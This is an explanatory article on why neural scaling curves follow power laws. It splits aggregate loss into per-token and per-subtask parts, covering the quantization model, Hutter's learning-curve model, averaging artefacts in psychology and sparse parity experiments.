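# Splitting neural scaling curves into per-token and per-subtask parts

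## What a scaling curve averages over

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. As researchers make these networks larger and train them longer on more text, the prediction error falls along a curve so regular that AI companies use it to plan their training runs.

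Nobody has settled why the curve has its shape. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the curves over many orders of magnitude but conceded that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear. One way to approach the problem is to split the error, which is an average, into its parts.

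### Loss and the curve it follows

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. If a model gives probability $q$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $\log(1/q)$, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, one that gives it 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The aggregate loss, or test loss, is the mean loss per token over text held out of training. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens.

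The scale axis is the quantity that experimenters increase. It can be the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the number of training steps (updates to the parameters) or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). On the step axis, all the points of a curve come from one network at successive stages of training, whereas on the parameter axis each point is a separate network. The test text stays the same in both cases, so experimenters can follow the loss on a particular token from point to point.

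Along each of these axes the aggregate loss is close to

$$L(x) = E + k\,x^{-a}$$

where $x$ is the position on the axis, $k$ sets the height of the curve and $a$ is the scaling exponent. The second term is a power law. The exponents are small: Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, which means that a doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by only about 0.95. They fitted their curves with $E$ at zero because they saw no flattening, but they also pointed out that the trend must level off at some point, since natural language has non-zero entropy. Entropy here is the unpredictability of the text itself. After "She ordered a" many continuations are open, and even a perfect predictor would have some loss.

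Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call $E$ the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss. The names rest on the fact that any model's expected cross-entropy exactly equals the entropy of the true distribution plus a non-negative penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the irreducible loss with the Bayes-optimal loss, the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The fitted value of $E$ is less certain, because reading it as an entropy requires assuming, as Henighan and colleagues do, that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the true distribution. They fitted an irreducible loss of about 3.1 nats per token for photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, but could not get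 a meaningful estimate for language, even with the largest models of 2020.

The power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the floor $E$ is subtracted from the loss. The formula then becomes $\log(L-E) = \log k - a \log x$, a line with slope $-a$. For example, if $E = 2$, $k = 4$ and $a = 1/2$, with losses in bits, the reducible loss at $x$ = 1, 4, 16 and 64 is 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Every fourfold increase in scale halves it, so the points fall on a straight line. The full loss is 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, which does not shrink by a constant ratio, so its plot curves. If the estimate of $E$ is wrong, some curvature remains, and fitting a straight line gives the wrong exponent.

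### The sum that always holds

Assign every token of the test text to exactly one part. Let $w_i$ be the share of the tokens in part $i$, and $\ell_i(x)$ the mean loss on that part at scale $x$. Then

$$L(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(x), \qquad \frac{dL}{dx} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{d\ell_i}{dx}.$$

The aggregate loss is the weighted mean of the component losses, and its slope is the weighted mean of their slopes. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any network and any way of grouping the tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, start from the case where each component is a single token and all the weights are equal.

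Three tokens with invented losses, in bits, show how it works:

| Scale $x$ | Token A | Token B | Token C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

The last column is the curve from the previous example, a perfect power law above a floor of 2, although no single token's curve is close to a power law. Each token's loss stays level, drops once and stays level again. The change in the mean is the average of the changes in the tokens: between $x = 4$ and $x = 16$, token B falls by 3 bits and the others don't change, so the mean falls by 1. But three tokens that each went 6, 4, 3, 2.5 would produce the same last column, so telling the two cases apart requires measuring the tokens individually.

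The mean in the example also stops falling. Every token has had its drop by $x = 64$, so the mean stays at 2.5 from then on, whereas the formula gives 2.25 at $x = 256$. A curve made of one-off drops keeps falling only while some parts have yet to drop.

The exponent and the floor do not carry over between the parts and the total as neatly as the loss and its slope do. Exponents do not add, because they are slopes on log-log axes. The total's exponent weights each part by its current share of the reducible loss, so parts near their floors count for little and slowly improving parts come to dominate. The floor is hard to identify because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, a model's loss on one word does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. The loss on a single token can even rise as the model improves. Suppose the true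 odds between two continuations are 90 to 10, and the test text contains the rarer one. A crude model that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit there, while a perfect model has a loss of 3.3 bits. Over many such places, the perfect model has a mean loss of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for the crude model.

### What the parts can be

The smallest unit in use is the token instance, which is one token in one particular context, such as the "Paris" in the fourth sentence of a test document. "Paris" in another sentence is a different instance with its own loss.

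The loss can also be split more coarsely, by position in the context. A model has only one earlier token to use when it predicts the second token of a passage, but it might have a thousand when it predicts the last. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write the loss as a plain average over positions. Each position has its own floor, which is the entropy that remains once a predictor has seen that many previous tokens. The parts do differ, since Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn short-range regularities early in training and longer-range ones only later.

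The loss can also be split by text domain. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, the loss on each fell with nearly the same exponent as the loss on their training distribution, at a roughly constant offset from it. Individual domains therefore scale much like the overall average, perhaps only because each domain is itself an average over many different things.

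A subtask is a type of input that needs its own computation. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an artificial dataset in which every input, unlike ordinary text, has a marker that identifies its subtask, so the inputs can be sorted by subtask without judgement.

Each of these splits assigns every test token to exactly one part, so the overall loss equals the average of the parts' losses, weighted by their shares of the tokens. This holds whatever the network does internally, so a split cannot be false, though it may be uninformative.

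Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that a network has either learned or not, such as one that retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. To write the loss as a sum over quanta, they assume that each prediction relies on at most one, though they suspect that most tokens in real text rely on several. They also assume that everything models learn is discrete, and if that is wrong, there are no separate quanta to sum over. They call this probably their riskiest assumption.

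The loss can also be split by direction in weight space, as long as the loss surface is close to bowl-shaped. This surface gives the loss at every setting of the parameters, and near a low point it is roughly a bowl. The height of a point in a bowl is exactly the sum of contributions from the bowl's principal axes, and training shrinks the error quickly along the steep axes and slowly along the shallow ones. Michaud and colleagues cite a related split by Bordelon and colleagues, who divided the error of kernel methods (models whose features stay fixed during training) into a sum over eigenmodes, the independent patterns that make up the kernel. Language models learn their features during training, and Cagnetta and colleagues think fixed-feature theories therefore offer limited guidance about them.

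An argument can also start from an exact average and come to depend on an assumption that may be false. Cagnetta and colleagues begin with the exact average over positions, but to obtain an exponent they replace it with an approximate sum of two kinds of error. The first is the entropy that remains when a model uses earlier tokens up to the longest distance its amount of training data allows. The second comes from using the tokens within that distance poorly. They assume that the second kind shrinks faster than the first. Under this assumption, the exponent follows from two measurable statistics of the text, and it matched their trained models well on two datasets. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks.

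*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* splits the cross-entropy itself into components to find which ones drive the scaling, rather than splitting the test text.

### Smooth totals and sudden abilities

Researchers study the parts of a scaling curve largely because the aggregate loss improves smoothly, while particular abilities sometimes appear to improve abruptly, leaving larger models performing in a qualitatively different way from smaller ones. The literature calls this emergence. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated it with a comparison to economics, where the smooth growth of a whole economy does not show which technologies drive it. They suggested that smooth improvement in loss might likewise conceal qualitative changes in capability.

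A smooth aggregate curve can hide sudden jumps. If a model's loss suddenly falls by 5 bits on a kind of token that makes up one in a million of the test text, the aggregate loss falls by only five millionths of a bit. This does not show that the aggregate curve actually hides jumps, and some apparent jumps may come from the scoring. Michaud and colleagues mention an objection from Schaeffer and colleagues that reported cases of emergence are artefacts of the metric. Suppose a task counts an answer as right only if all ten of its tokens are right, and a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99. The score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%, while the loss per token falls from 0.32 bits to 0.15 to 0.01. Component curves avoid this problem because they measure loss in the same units as the total, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot explain a sharp drop in the loss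 on a single token.

### Where the power law could come from

Wang and colleagues set out three candidate explanations for the shape of the total.

The power law could come from the overall dynamics of training, which depend on the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), the schedule of step sizes, and noise. Kaplan and colleagues attributed the power law in training steps to the interplay of the optimiser with the loss surface, and suggested that it carries information about how sharply that surface curves in different directions. On this account, it matters little which tokens the test text contains. The account fits best when loss is plotted against training steps. When loss is plotted against parameter count, each point is a different network, ideally trained to the end, and a further explanation is needed for why the final losses follow a power law.

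Alternatively, every token could follow its own power law. The average would then follow one too, and would do so cleanly if the exponents were similar. Early evidence seemed to favour this. Henighan and colleagues measured the loss of each of their image models on a thousand individual test images and found that essentially every image followed a smooth power law plus a constant. A quick look at randomly chosen passages of text gave the same pattern. However, each image consists of 3,072 tokens, so its curve is already an average over thousands of parts, and the table above shows how little such a curve reveals about those parts. The result therefore fits the next explanation about as well as this one.

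The remaining possibility is that the loss on different tokens drops at different points along the axis, and that the power law comes from how those points are spread out. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation because of the token curves they measured. The first explanation could still be partly right, since the optimiser might affect when each token's loss drops. To produce a power law, the loss that has yet to fall must shrink along the axis at the right rate, and Michaud and colleagues derive such a rate from how often each quantum is useful.

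## How separate parts can add up to a power law

In a few lines, Michaud and colleagues derive a power law in the loss from the usefulness of quanta, with one exponent for parameters and a smaller one for data and training steps.

### The quantization hypotheses

The model rests on three hypotheses, which Michaud and colleagues call informal conjectures. The first is that many natural prediction problems break down into discrete quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so an optimally trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network learns more of them in the same order. The third is that how often the quanta are used follows a power law.

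Without a fixed order, a network that has learned 10 of 1,000 quanta could have learned any of about $10^{23}$ different sets of ten, each with its own loss. If all networks learn the quanta in the same order, only one of those sets occurs, so the loss depends only on the number of quanta learned, $n$.

Let $k$ now stand for a quantum's place in the list. The use frequency of quantum $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}, \qquad a > 0,$$

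where $\zeta(a+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(a+1)}$ over all $k$, a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. This is a form of Zipf's law, best known from word counts, where the most common word in a text occurs about twice as often as the runner-up and three times as often as the word in third place. For $a = 0.4$ the constant is about 3.11. The most useful quantum then helps with 32% of samples, the tenth with 1.3% and the thousandth with 0.002%.

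To get from frequencies to loss, suppose that each sample relies on one quantum, and that its expected loss is $E + d$ while the network lacks that quantum and $E$ afterwards. Suppose also that $d$ is the same for every quantum. After $n$ quanta, the reducible loss is $d$ times the share of samples whose quantum lies further down the list:

$$L_n - E = d\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{d}{\zeta(a+1)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{d}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\,n^{-a}.$$

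Summing the use frequencies of the quanta not yet learned lowers the exponent by one, so frequencies with exponent $a+1$ give a loss with exponent $a$. With $a = 0.4$, a network that has learned 10 quanta still has the higher loss on 31% of samples. This falls to 13% after 100 quanta and 5% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta cuts the reducible loss to about 40% of its previous value.

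The power law in the loss comes from the power law in the use frequencies. If each quantum were instead used half as often as the one before it, the share of samples beyond the $n$th would be $2^{-n}$, and the loss would fall exponentially with $n$. So the model explains one power law by assuming another, and doesn't explain why use frequencies would follow it. Word counts roughly follow a power law, which makes the assumption plausible, but quanta are skills rather than words, and nobody can directly count how often a skill is useful.

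### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

Experimenters control the number of quanta only indirectly, through the network size, the training set and the length of training, so the model needs a rule for how many quanta each of these allows. Michaud and colleagues offer one possible mechanism for each, and every mechanism adds its own assumption.

For parameters, they assume that the network's capacity limits how many quanta it can learn and that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A network with $N$ parameters then has room for $n \approx N/C$ quanta. Since $n$ is proportional to $N$, the reducible loss falls as $N^{-a}$.

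For data, they consider a network with capacity to spare that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of $D$ samples. They assume that it learns a quantum once the training set contains at least $\tau$ samples that use it. Networks trained on small algorithmic tasks show thresholds of this kind. About $Dp_k$ of the samples use quantum $k$, so the last quantum the network can learn is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. Solving for $n$ gives

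$$n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(a+1)}, \qquad L(D) - E \propto D^{-a/(a+1)}.$$

For example, let $a = 0.4$ and $\tau = 100$. With a million training samples, the network can learn about 320 quanta, which leaves 8% of samples with the higher loss. With ten million, it can learn about 1,660, and the share drops to 4%.

For training steps, they assume that the network sees fresh data throughout and that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. They reason that a rarely used quantum contributes little to the gradient, the signal that tells the optimiser how to change the parameters, so the network learns it slowly. If the most useful quantum takes $T$ steps, quantum $n$ takes $Tn^{a+1}$ steps. After $S$ steps the network has learned $(S/T)^{1/(a+1)}$ quanta, and the exponent is again $a/(a+1)$. This calculation assumes that the network learns all the quanta in parallel,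 each at its own speed. If it learned them one at a time, the total number of steps would be proportional to $n^{a+2}$, and the exponent would be $a/(a+2)$.

With $a = 0.4$, the model predicts an exponent of 0.4 for parameters and $0.4/1.4 \approx 0.286$ for both data and steps. If the network learned one quantum at a time, the exponent for steps would be 0.167. The exponents for parameters and data differ because each additional quantum requires the same number of parameters, but rarer quanta require more data. To double the number of quanta, a network needs twice the parameters but $2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$ times the data.

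A measured exponent for parameters therefore predicts the exponent for data, with nothing left to adjust. Measurements only partly support this prediction. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095, which is larger than the parameter exponent rather than smaller. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and found the results messy, though most of those from one study, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, did have the smaller exponent for data. Even on artificial data built to satisfy the hypotheses, the exponents match the prediction only roughly.

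Part of the trouble may be that the model treats capacity and data as separate limits, with the tighter one setting the number of quanta. Extra parameters would then be useless to a network short of data. But in practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, and a developer can trade parameters against data to reach a given loss, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption that quanta are equal in size also looks doubtful if they range from recalling a single fact to carrying out an algorithm. If later quanta needed more capacity, a given increase in parameters would add fewer of them, and the parameter exponent would fall below $a$.

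### When quanta remove different amounts of loss

The derivation also assumed that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount, $d$, on the samples that use it. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues work through two alternatives.

In one of them, each quantum is responsible for predicting a particular token. Until the network has learned it, the network can only guess from how common the token is, which gives a loss of $\log(1/p_k)$. Once it has learned the quantum, the loss is zero. Rare quanta then remove more loss per use than common ones, and the total becomes

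$$L_n \approx n^{-a}\,(A + B\log n),$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend only on $a$. The logarithm grows so slowly that the curve approaches a power law with exponent $a$ when $n$ is very large. The approach is slow, though. For $a = 0.4$, the slope of this curve on log-log axes corresponds to an exponent of 0.27 at $n = 100$, 0.32 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 0.34 at a million. Someone who fitted a straight line to any limited stretch of it would get a respectable fit and an exponent that was too low.

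In the other alternative, the starting loss is again $\log(1/p_k)$, but learning the quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a constant factor $C$ (not the capacity from before). Every quantum then lowers the loss by $\log C$, whatever the starting loss, and the result is a pure power law plus a constant. Differences in difficulty between samples therefore don't affect the exponent, as long as the improvement is the same size everywhere.

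The same algebra applies if the loss removed by quantum $k$ is proportional to $k^c$, with $c$ smaller than $a$. The terms in the tail then go as $k^{-(a+1)+c}$, and the exponent in $n$ becomes $a - c$. A scaling curve with exponent 0.4 could come from use frequencies with $a = 0.4$ and equal improvements, or from $a = 0.6$ and improvements that grow as $k^{0.2}$. We therefore can't use the total loss alone to separate how often the parts matter from how much they matter. The order of learning also becomes less certain, because the quantum that helps most overall may no longer be the one that helps most often.

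### Hutter's model of learning by lookup

The exponent $a/(a+1)$ for data predates the quantization model. Hutter (2021) derived it in *Learning Curve Theory* from what he intended as the simplest model that could produce power-law learning curves with a range of exponents. The errors of ordinary statistical models with a fixed number of parameters fall as $D^{-1/2}$ or $D^{-1}$, which is too fast to match neural networks, whose measured exponents are usually well below one half. He conjectured that any explanation of small exponents needs data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always more to learn.

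In his model every input is a single feature, such as a word, and each feature has one fixed label. The learner is a lookup table. It stores each feature it sees along with its label, answers correctly whenever that feature comes up again, and makes an error whenever a feature is new. One occurrence is enough to learn a feature for good. If feature $k$ has frequency $p_k$, the chance that it has not occurred in $D$ training samples and then turns up in the test is $p_k(1-p_k)^D$, so the expected error is

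$$\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k)^D \approx \sum_k p_k\,e^{-p_kD}.$$

Features much more common than $1/D$ have almost certainly appeared in training, and much rarer ones seldom come up in the test, so most of the error comes from features whose frequency is close to $1/D$. When the frequencies follow $k^{-(a+1)}$, the error falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$. The exponent is 1/2 for $a = 1$ and about 0.09 for $a = 0.1$. The exponents Hutter fitted to the error curves for such data were close to both values.

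If there are finitely many features, all equally common, the error decays exponentially. If the frequencies instead fall off exponentially with $k$, the error follows a power law with exponent 1, which is much steeper than what people usually measure in large networks. Hutter also tried real text, using the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard collection of files. More than half of the distinct words in the sample occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at moderate $D$, but then the error began to drop faster because the table was running out of new words to learn from the finite sample.

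The two models agree on the data exponent because thresholds of one and $\tau$ occurrences differ only by a constant factor in $D$. But chance matters more when the threshold is one. A feature that occurs once per 1,000 samples on average will turn up within the first 105 samples in a tenth of training runs, and will still be missing after 2,300 in another tenth. If the network needed 100 occurrences, it would typically learn the feature after about 90,000 to 110,000 samples. Michaud and colleagues use this difference to argue for their threshold, describing Hutter's curves as having high variance.

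How much of that variance would show up in practice depends on the scoring. Hutter scores one new sample at a time, so each error is either 0 or 1, and once errors are rare the scatter is far larger than the mean. If the expected error is 1%, it takes well over 100 runs to see a clean curve. But when he averages the errors over the course of a run, the exponent stays the same and a single run gives a smooth curve, which is already excellent at about 500 samples. A large test set would have a similar effect, since it averages over many predictions. The remaining randomness is mostly in the individual parts, where it can change when a particular feature is learned.

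Hutter calls his model totally unrealistic for deep learning, but he believes it captures a true reason for scaling with data. Its lookup table never generalises from one feature to another, and the model does not explain scaling with parameters. Michaud and colleagues added an explanation of parameter scaling and let a quantum be any skill, including one that works on inputs the network has never seen.

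*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a later extension, gives some reason for the threshold. It considers artificial data generated by layers of rules, somewhat as a grammar builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. It assumes that a network learns a rule once there are enough samples to distinguish the correlations it produces from chance. When all the rules are equally common, they become detectable at about the same amount of data, and the error follows an S-shaped curve with one main drop. Experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed this. Discrete parts therefore add up to a power law only if their drops are spread out along the horizontal axis, and unequal frequencies are one way to spread them.

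### Three ways to build the same curve

These models show that discrete parts can produce a power law. It doesn't follow that a power law is evidence of discrete parts, and an invented example makes the gap plain. Take the curve

$$L(t) = (1+t)^{-1/2},$$

where $t$ is a position on the scale axis, say thousands of training steps. The loss starts at 1, has a floor of zero, and for large $t$ is a power law with exponent 1/2. (The quantization model gives this exponent for data or steps when $a = 1$.) At least three quite different populations of tokens have exactly this average.

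In one population, every token follows the curve itself. All of them improve together, and the average of identical curves is the same curve.

In another example, each token's loss stays at 1 until some moment and then drops to 0. Suppose the share of tokens that drop after time $t$ is $(1+t)^{-1/2}$. At time $t$, these tokens contribute 1 each and the rest contribute 0, so the average loss is $(1+t)^{-1/2}$. The quantization model uses this pattern.

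The tokens could also decay exponentially, with losses $e^{-\lambda t}$ and a different rate $\lambda$ for each. To get the right average, draw the rates from a Gamma distribution with shape 1/2 and scale 1. This is a distribution over positive numbers whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}e^{-\lambda}$, so it piles up near zero. Half of the tokens halve their loss in about 3 units of $t$ or less, but the slowest tenth need at least 88. Averaging over the rates gives

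$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{\lambda^{-1/2}e^{-\lambda}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,d\lambda = (1+t)^{-1/2}.$$

No single token's loss in this population follows a power law. The total loss keeps falling slowly because the fast tokens are learned early, so the slower ones make up a growing share of the remaining loss.

The averages agree at every value of $t$, but the tokens behind them look nothing alike:

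| How the tokens behave | Token losses at $t = 3$ (mean 0.5) | Token losses at $t = 99$ (mean 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the total | all at 0.5 | all at 0.1 |
| Each drops once | 50% at 1, 50% at 0 | 10% at 1, 90% at 0 |
| Each decays exponentially | 21% above 0.9, 58% between 0.1 and 0.9, the rest below 0.1 | 4% above 0.9, 13% between 0.1 and 0.9, 83% below 0.1 |

The two cases also distribute the improvement differently. Between $t = 99$ and $t = 399$, the mean falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If every token follows the mean, each improves by 0.05. If each token drops once, 5% of the tokens improve by 1 and the other 95% don't change.

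Any curve that falls steadily from 1 to 0 can be the average of tokens whose losses each drop once, if the drops are timed to match it. A model made of one-off drops will therefore fit any smooth scaling curve if the times can be chosen freely, so the fit is not evidence for the model. The quantization model is easier to falsify because it derives the times from use frequencies and links the exponents on different axes.

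### Measurements that tell the populations apart

In the invented example, a histogram of token losses at one point on the axis would distinguish the three cases. If every token's loss followed the total, the histogram at $t = 99$ would have one spike at 0.1. If each token's loss dropped once, it would have two spikes, at 0 and 1. If each token's loss decayed exponentially, the losses would be spread over the whole range, with most of them near zero.

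In real text, tokens have different starting losses and floors. This makes the histogram unreliable, because a high loss on a token may be entropy that no model could remove. A second histogram from a larger model helps only a little, since it doesn't show which tokens' losses changed. Researchers have to track how the loss on each token instance changes along the scaling axis.

The most useful quantity is then the width of the fall, which is the ratio of the scale at which a token has completed 90% of its total improvement to the scale at which it has completed 10%. This ratio is 1 for a token that drops all at once, about 22 for an exponential decay, whatever the rate, and about 420 for a token that follows $(1+t)^{-1/2}$. Timing also matters, because tokens that all follow the total would improve together, whereas in the other populations the falls occur at widely scattered scales.

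These ratios also indicate how closely spaced the measurements must be. If each model in a series is ten times the scale of the one before, an exponential decay is nearly over within one or two steps, and with a little noise it would look like a sudden drop. If each model is twice the scale of the one before, four or five measurements fall within the decay and its shape is visible.

Averaging over groups of tokens or over training runs before measuring brings the original problem back. In Hutter's lookup model, the learner gets a feature wrong until it first occurs in training and right from then on, so the feature's error in a single run is a step. The time of that first occurrence is random, so the feature's average error over many runs decays exponentially, as $e^{-p_kD}$. Whether the learner belongs to the population of sudden drops or of exponential decays therefore depends on whether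 its error is averaged over runs.

Repeated runs are still useful. Michaud and colleagues point out that an apparent jump in a token's loss could be noise, and suggest training several networks of each size from different random starting points to see whether the mean loss falls smoothly. A smooth mean would not rule out jumps, for the reason just given. Looking at each run separately would be more informative. If the token's loss drops sharply in every run, but at somewhat different scales, the drop is probably real and only the scale at which it happens is random.

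Even perfect token curves could reveal only so much about quanta. The loss on a token that depends on one quantum drops once, but a "polygenic" token, which depends on many quanta scattered along the list, improves in so many small steps that its curve may look smooth. If every token were polygenic in this way, each token's curve might resemble the total loss curve. Sharp drops would therefore support the hypothesis of discrete quanta, but smooth curves would not refute it, because its defenders can say that those tokens are polygenic. Michaud and colleagues note that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that it could be simpler to assume a smooth underlying process than a great many hidden steps.

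### The averaging problem in psychology

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals and people instead of tokens. A learning curve usually shows a group's average performance over successive trials, and it usually rises gradually. The review *Slow or sudden* traces objections to averaging to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying the individual as an individual.

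Estes stated the objection in general form in 1956. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts his warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, and his conclusion that averaged data generally cannot show the form of the individual curves. The article also describes a case that closely resembles the tokens whose loss drops once. People who have to sort objects into categories may discover the rule suddenly, but at different times. The group's average in any block of trials then mixes people who have found the rule with people who haven't, so it climbs gradually even if nobody learned gradually.

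People get faster at a task as they repeat it, with large gains early on and smaller ones later. For decades many psychologists described the relation between average response time and practice as a power law, and some treated it as a basic fact about skill. In 2000, however, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported that the curves of individual learners were exponential. On their account, the power law was an artefact of averaging over people who learn at different rates, just as it is for the tokens with Gamma-distributed rates. Under an exponential law, a learner removes the same fraction of the remaining delay with each equal amount of practice, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks.

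Simulations had shown that averages of curves with other shapes can look like power laws, and *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) proved mathematically that averaging can produce power functions. Whether averaging explains a particular set of data still depends on the shapes of the individual curves. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) accepted that the power law came from averaging but questioned whether the individual curves were plain exponentials. In a clear majority of the types of experiment it examined, the results supported a delayed exponential. The comparison also accounted for differences in the formulas' flexibility, because otherwise the most flexible formula tends to fit best whether or not it describes the learning.

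Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam made the strongest case for sudden learning in 2004. They looked at individual records from several standard experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice, including conditioned responses and maze learning. The group averages rose gradually, but individual animals typically went abruptly from an untrained to a well-trained level of responding, often in nearly a single step. They concluded that the gradual curve in these experiments was an artefact of group averaging.

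Harris, at the University of Sydney, followed an earlier suggestion and fitted flexible S-shaped curves (Weibull functions) to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats. The rats often began to respond late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually rather than in a step. A different formula fitted each rat equally well. In this formula, the strength of the learned association grows smoothly from the first trial, and the rat starts to respond only once that strength passes a threshold. A long flat stretch followed by a rise is therefore compatible with steady learning that does not yet show in behaviour. Similarly, when a token's loss stays level and then falls, the network may have been building up the necessary computation during the level stretch.

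Individual records are also noisier than averages. Estes returned to the question half a century later in Estes and Maddox (2005), *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes*, which treated the choice between fitting individuals and fitting averages as a trade-off between two kinds of risk. Researchers who study neural networks can reduce the noise more easily than psychologists can, because an animal learns from the trials used to measure it and can't be returned to its untrained state. Scoring a network on a test text leaves its parameters unchanged, so researchers can record its loss on the same token at every stage of training without affecting what it learns. They can also train another network from scratch to see whether the same drop occurs again.

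## Trying the method where the parts are known

Researchers who split up the loss on ordinary text don't know what the parts are or whether the network learns them in the way the theory assumes. An odd result could mean that they have the wrong parts or that the theory is wrong about how the network learns them. On synthetic data, the experimenter writes the subtasks and chooses how often each one appears, so only the network's behaviour is unknown. Wang and colleagues add that the experimenter can change the mix of easy and hard problems without changing the rest of the training, which is difficult with natural text.

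### Multitask sparse parity

The artificial dataset of Michaud and colleagues consists of parity problems. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. Each input is a string made up of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed, randomly chosen subset of the task bits, and the network has to output the parity of that subset.

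A small version might have four subtasks and eight task bits, with 0100 01100110 as one input. The second control bit is 1, so the input belongs to subtask 2. In this example, the subset for subtask 2 is task bits 2 and 7. Both are 1, so the answer is 0. Flipping task bit 2 would change the answer to 1, while flipping task bit 3 would not change it. The network is trained only on inputs and correct answers, with no list of which bits matter.

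If the answer to a parity problem depends on three bits and a network has found only two, the third still flips the answer half the time, so the network does no better than guessing. Its loss stays at 1 bit until it uses all three bits, and then the loss can fall to zero. The dataset therefore satisfies several assumptions of the quantization model by design: each input relies on one subtask, each subtask removes the same amount of loss, and the experimenters set the subtask frequencies to follow a power law. The design leaves open whether a network learns the subtasks in order of frequency, and how quickly.

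The main experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits. Each subtask used 3 of the task bits, so there were 161,700 possible subsets. With $a = 0.4$, the frequency of subtask $k$ was proportional to $k^{-1.4}$. A training batch of 20,000 inputs contained, on average, about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and about one of the rarest. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps. To measure scaling with data, Michaud and colleagues used a sufficiently wide network and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million samples.

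During training, the loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Each subtask also had a rough threshold for the number of parameters and another for the amount of data, below which networks did not learn it. The mean loss was close to a power law in training time, parameters and data.

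An ordinary network can therefore produce a power law in the way the quantization model describes, which is all that Michaud and colleagues claim from this experiment. The experiment doesn't show that language models work this way. Text has no control bits to identify which skill is needed, and the skills it requires presumably overlap, whereas these subtasks have nothing in common. Parity also makes gradual improvement on a subtask difficult, so the sharp drops may reflect parity more than how networks learn in general. If partial knowledge had been useful, the subtask curves might have been gradual.

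### Where the exponents differ from the theory

For training steps, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.45, well above the predicted 0.286.

The loss on individual subtasks shows part of the reason. Michaud and colleagues recorded how many steps the network took to bring the loss on each subtask below 0.1 bits. The theory assumes that this time is proportional to $1/p_k$, but it scaled more like $p_k^{-0.81}$, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than ten. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates in a way that partly compensates for the small gradients of rare subtasks. That might have helped the network learn them sooner, but Michaud and colleagues leave the cause open.

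If learning time is proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, subtask $n$ takes a number of steps proportional to $n^{0.81 \times 1.4} = n^{1.134}$. The loss after $S$ steps then falls as $S^{-0.4/1.134}$, an exponent of 0.353. This closes only about two fifths of the gap between 0.286 and 0.45.

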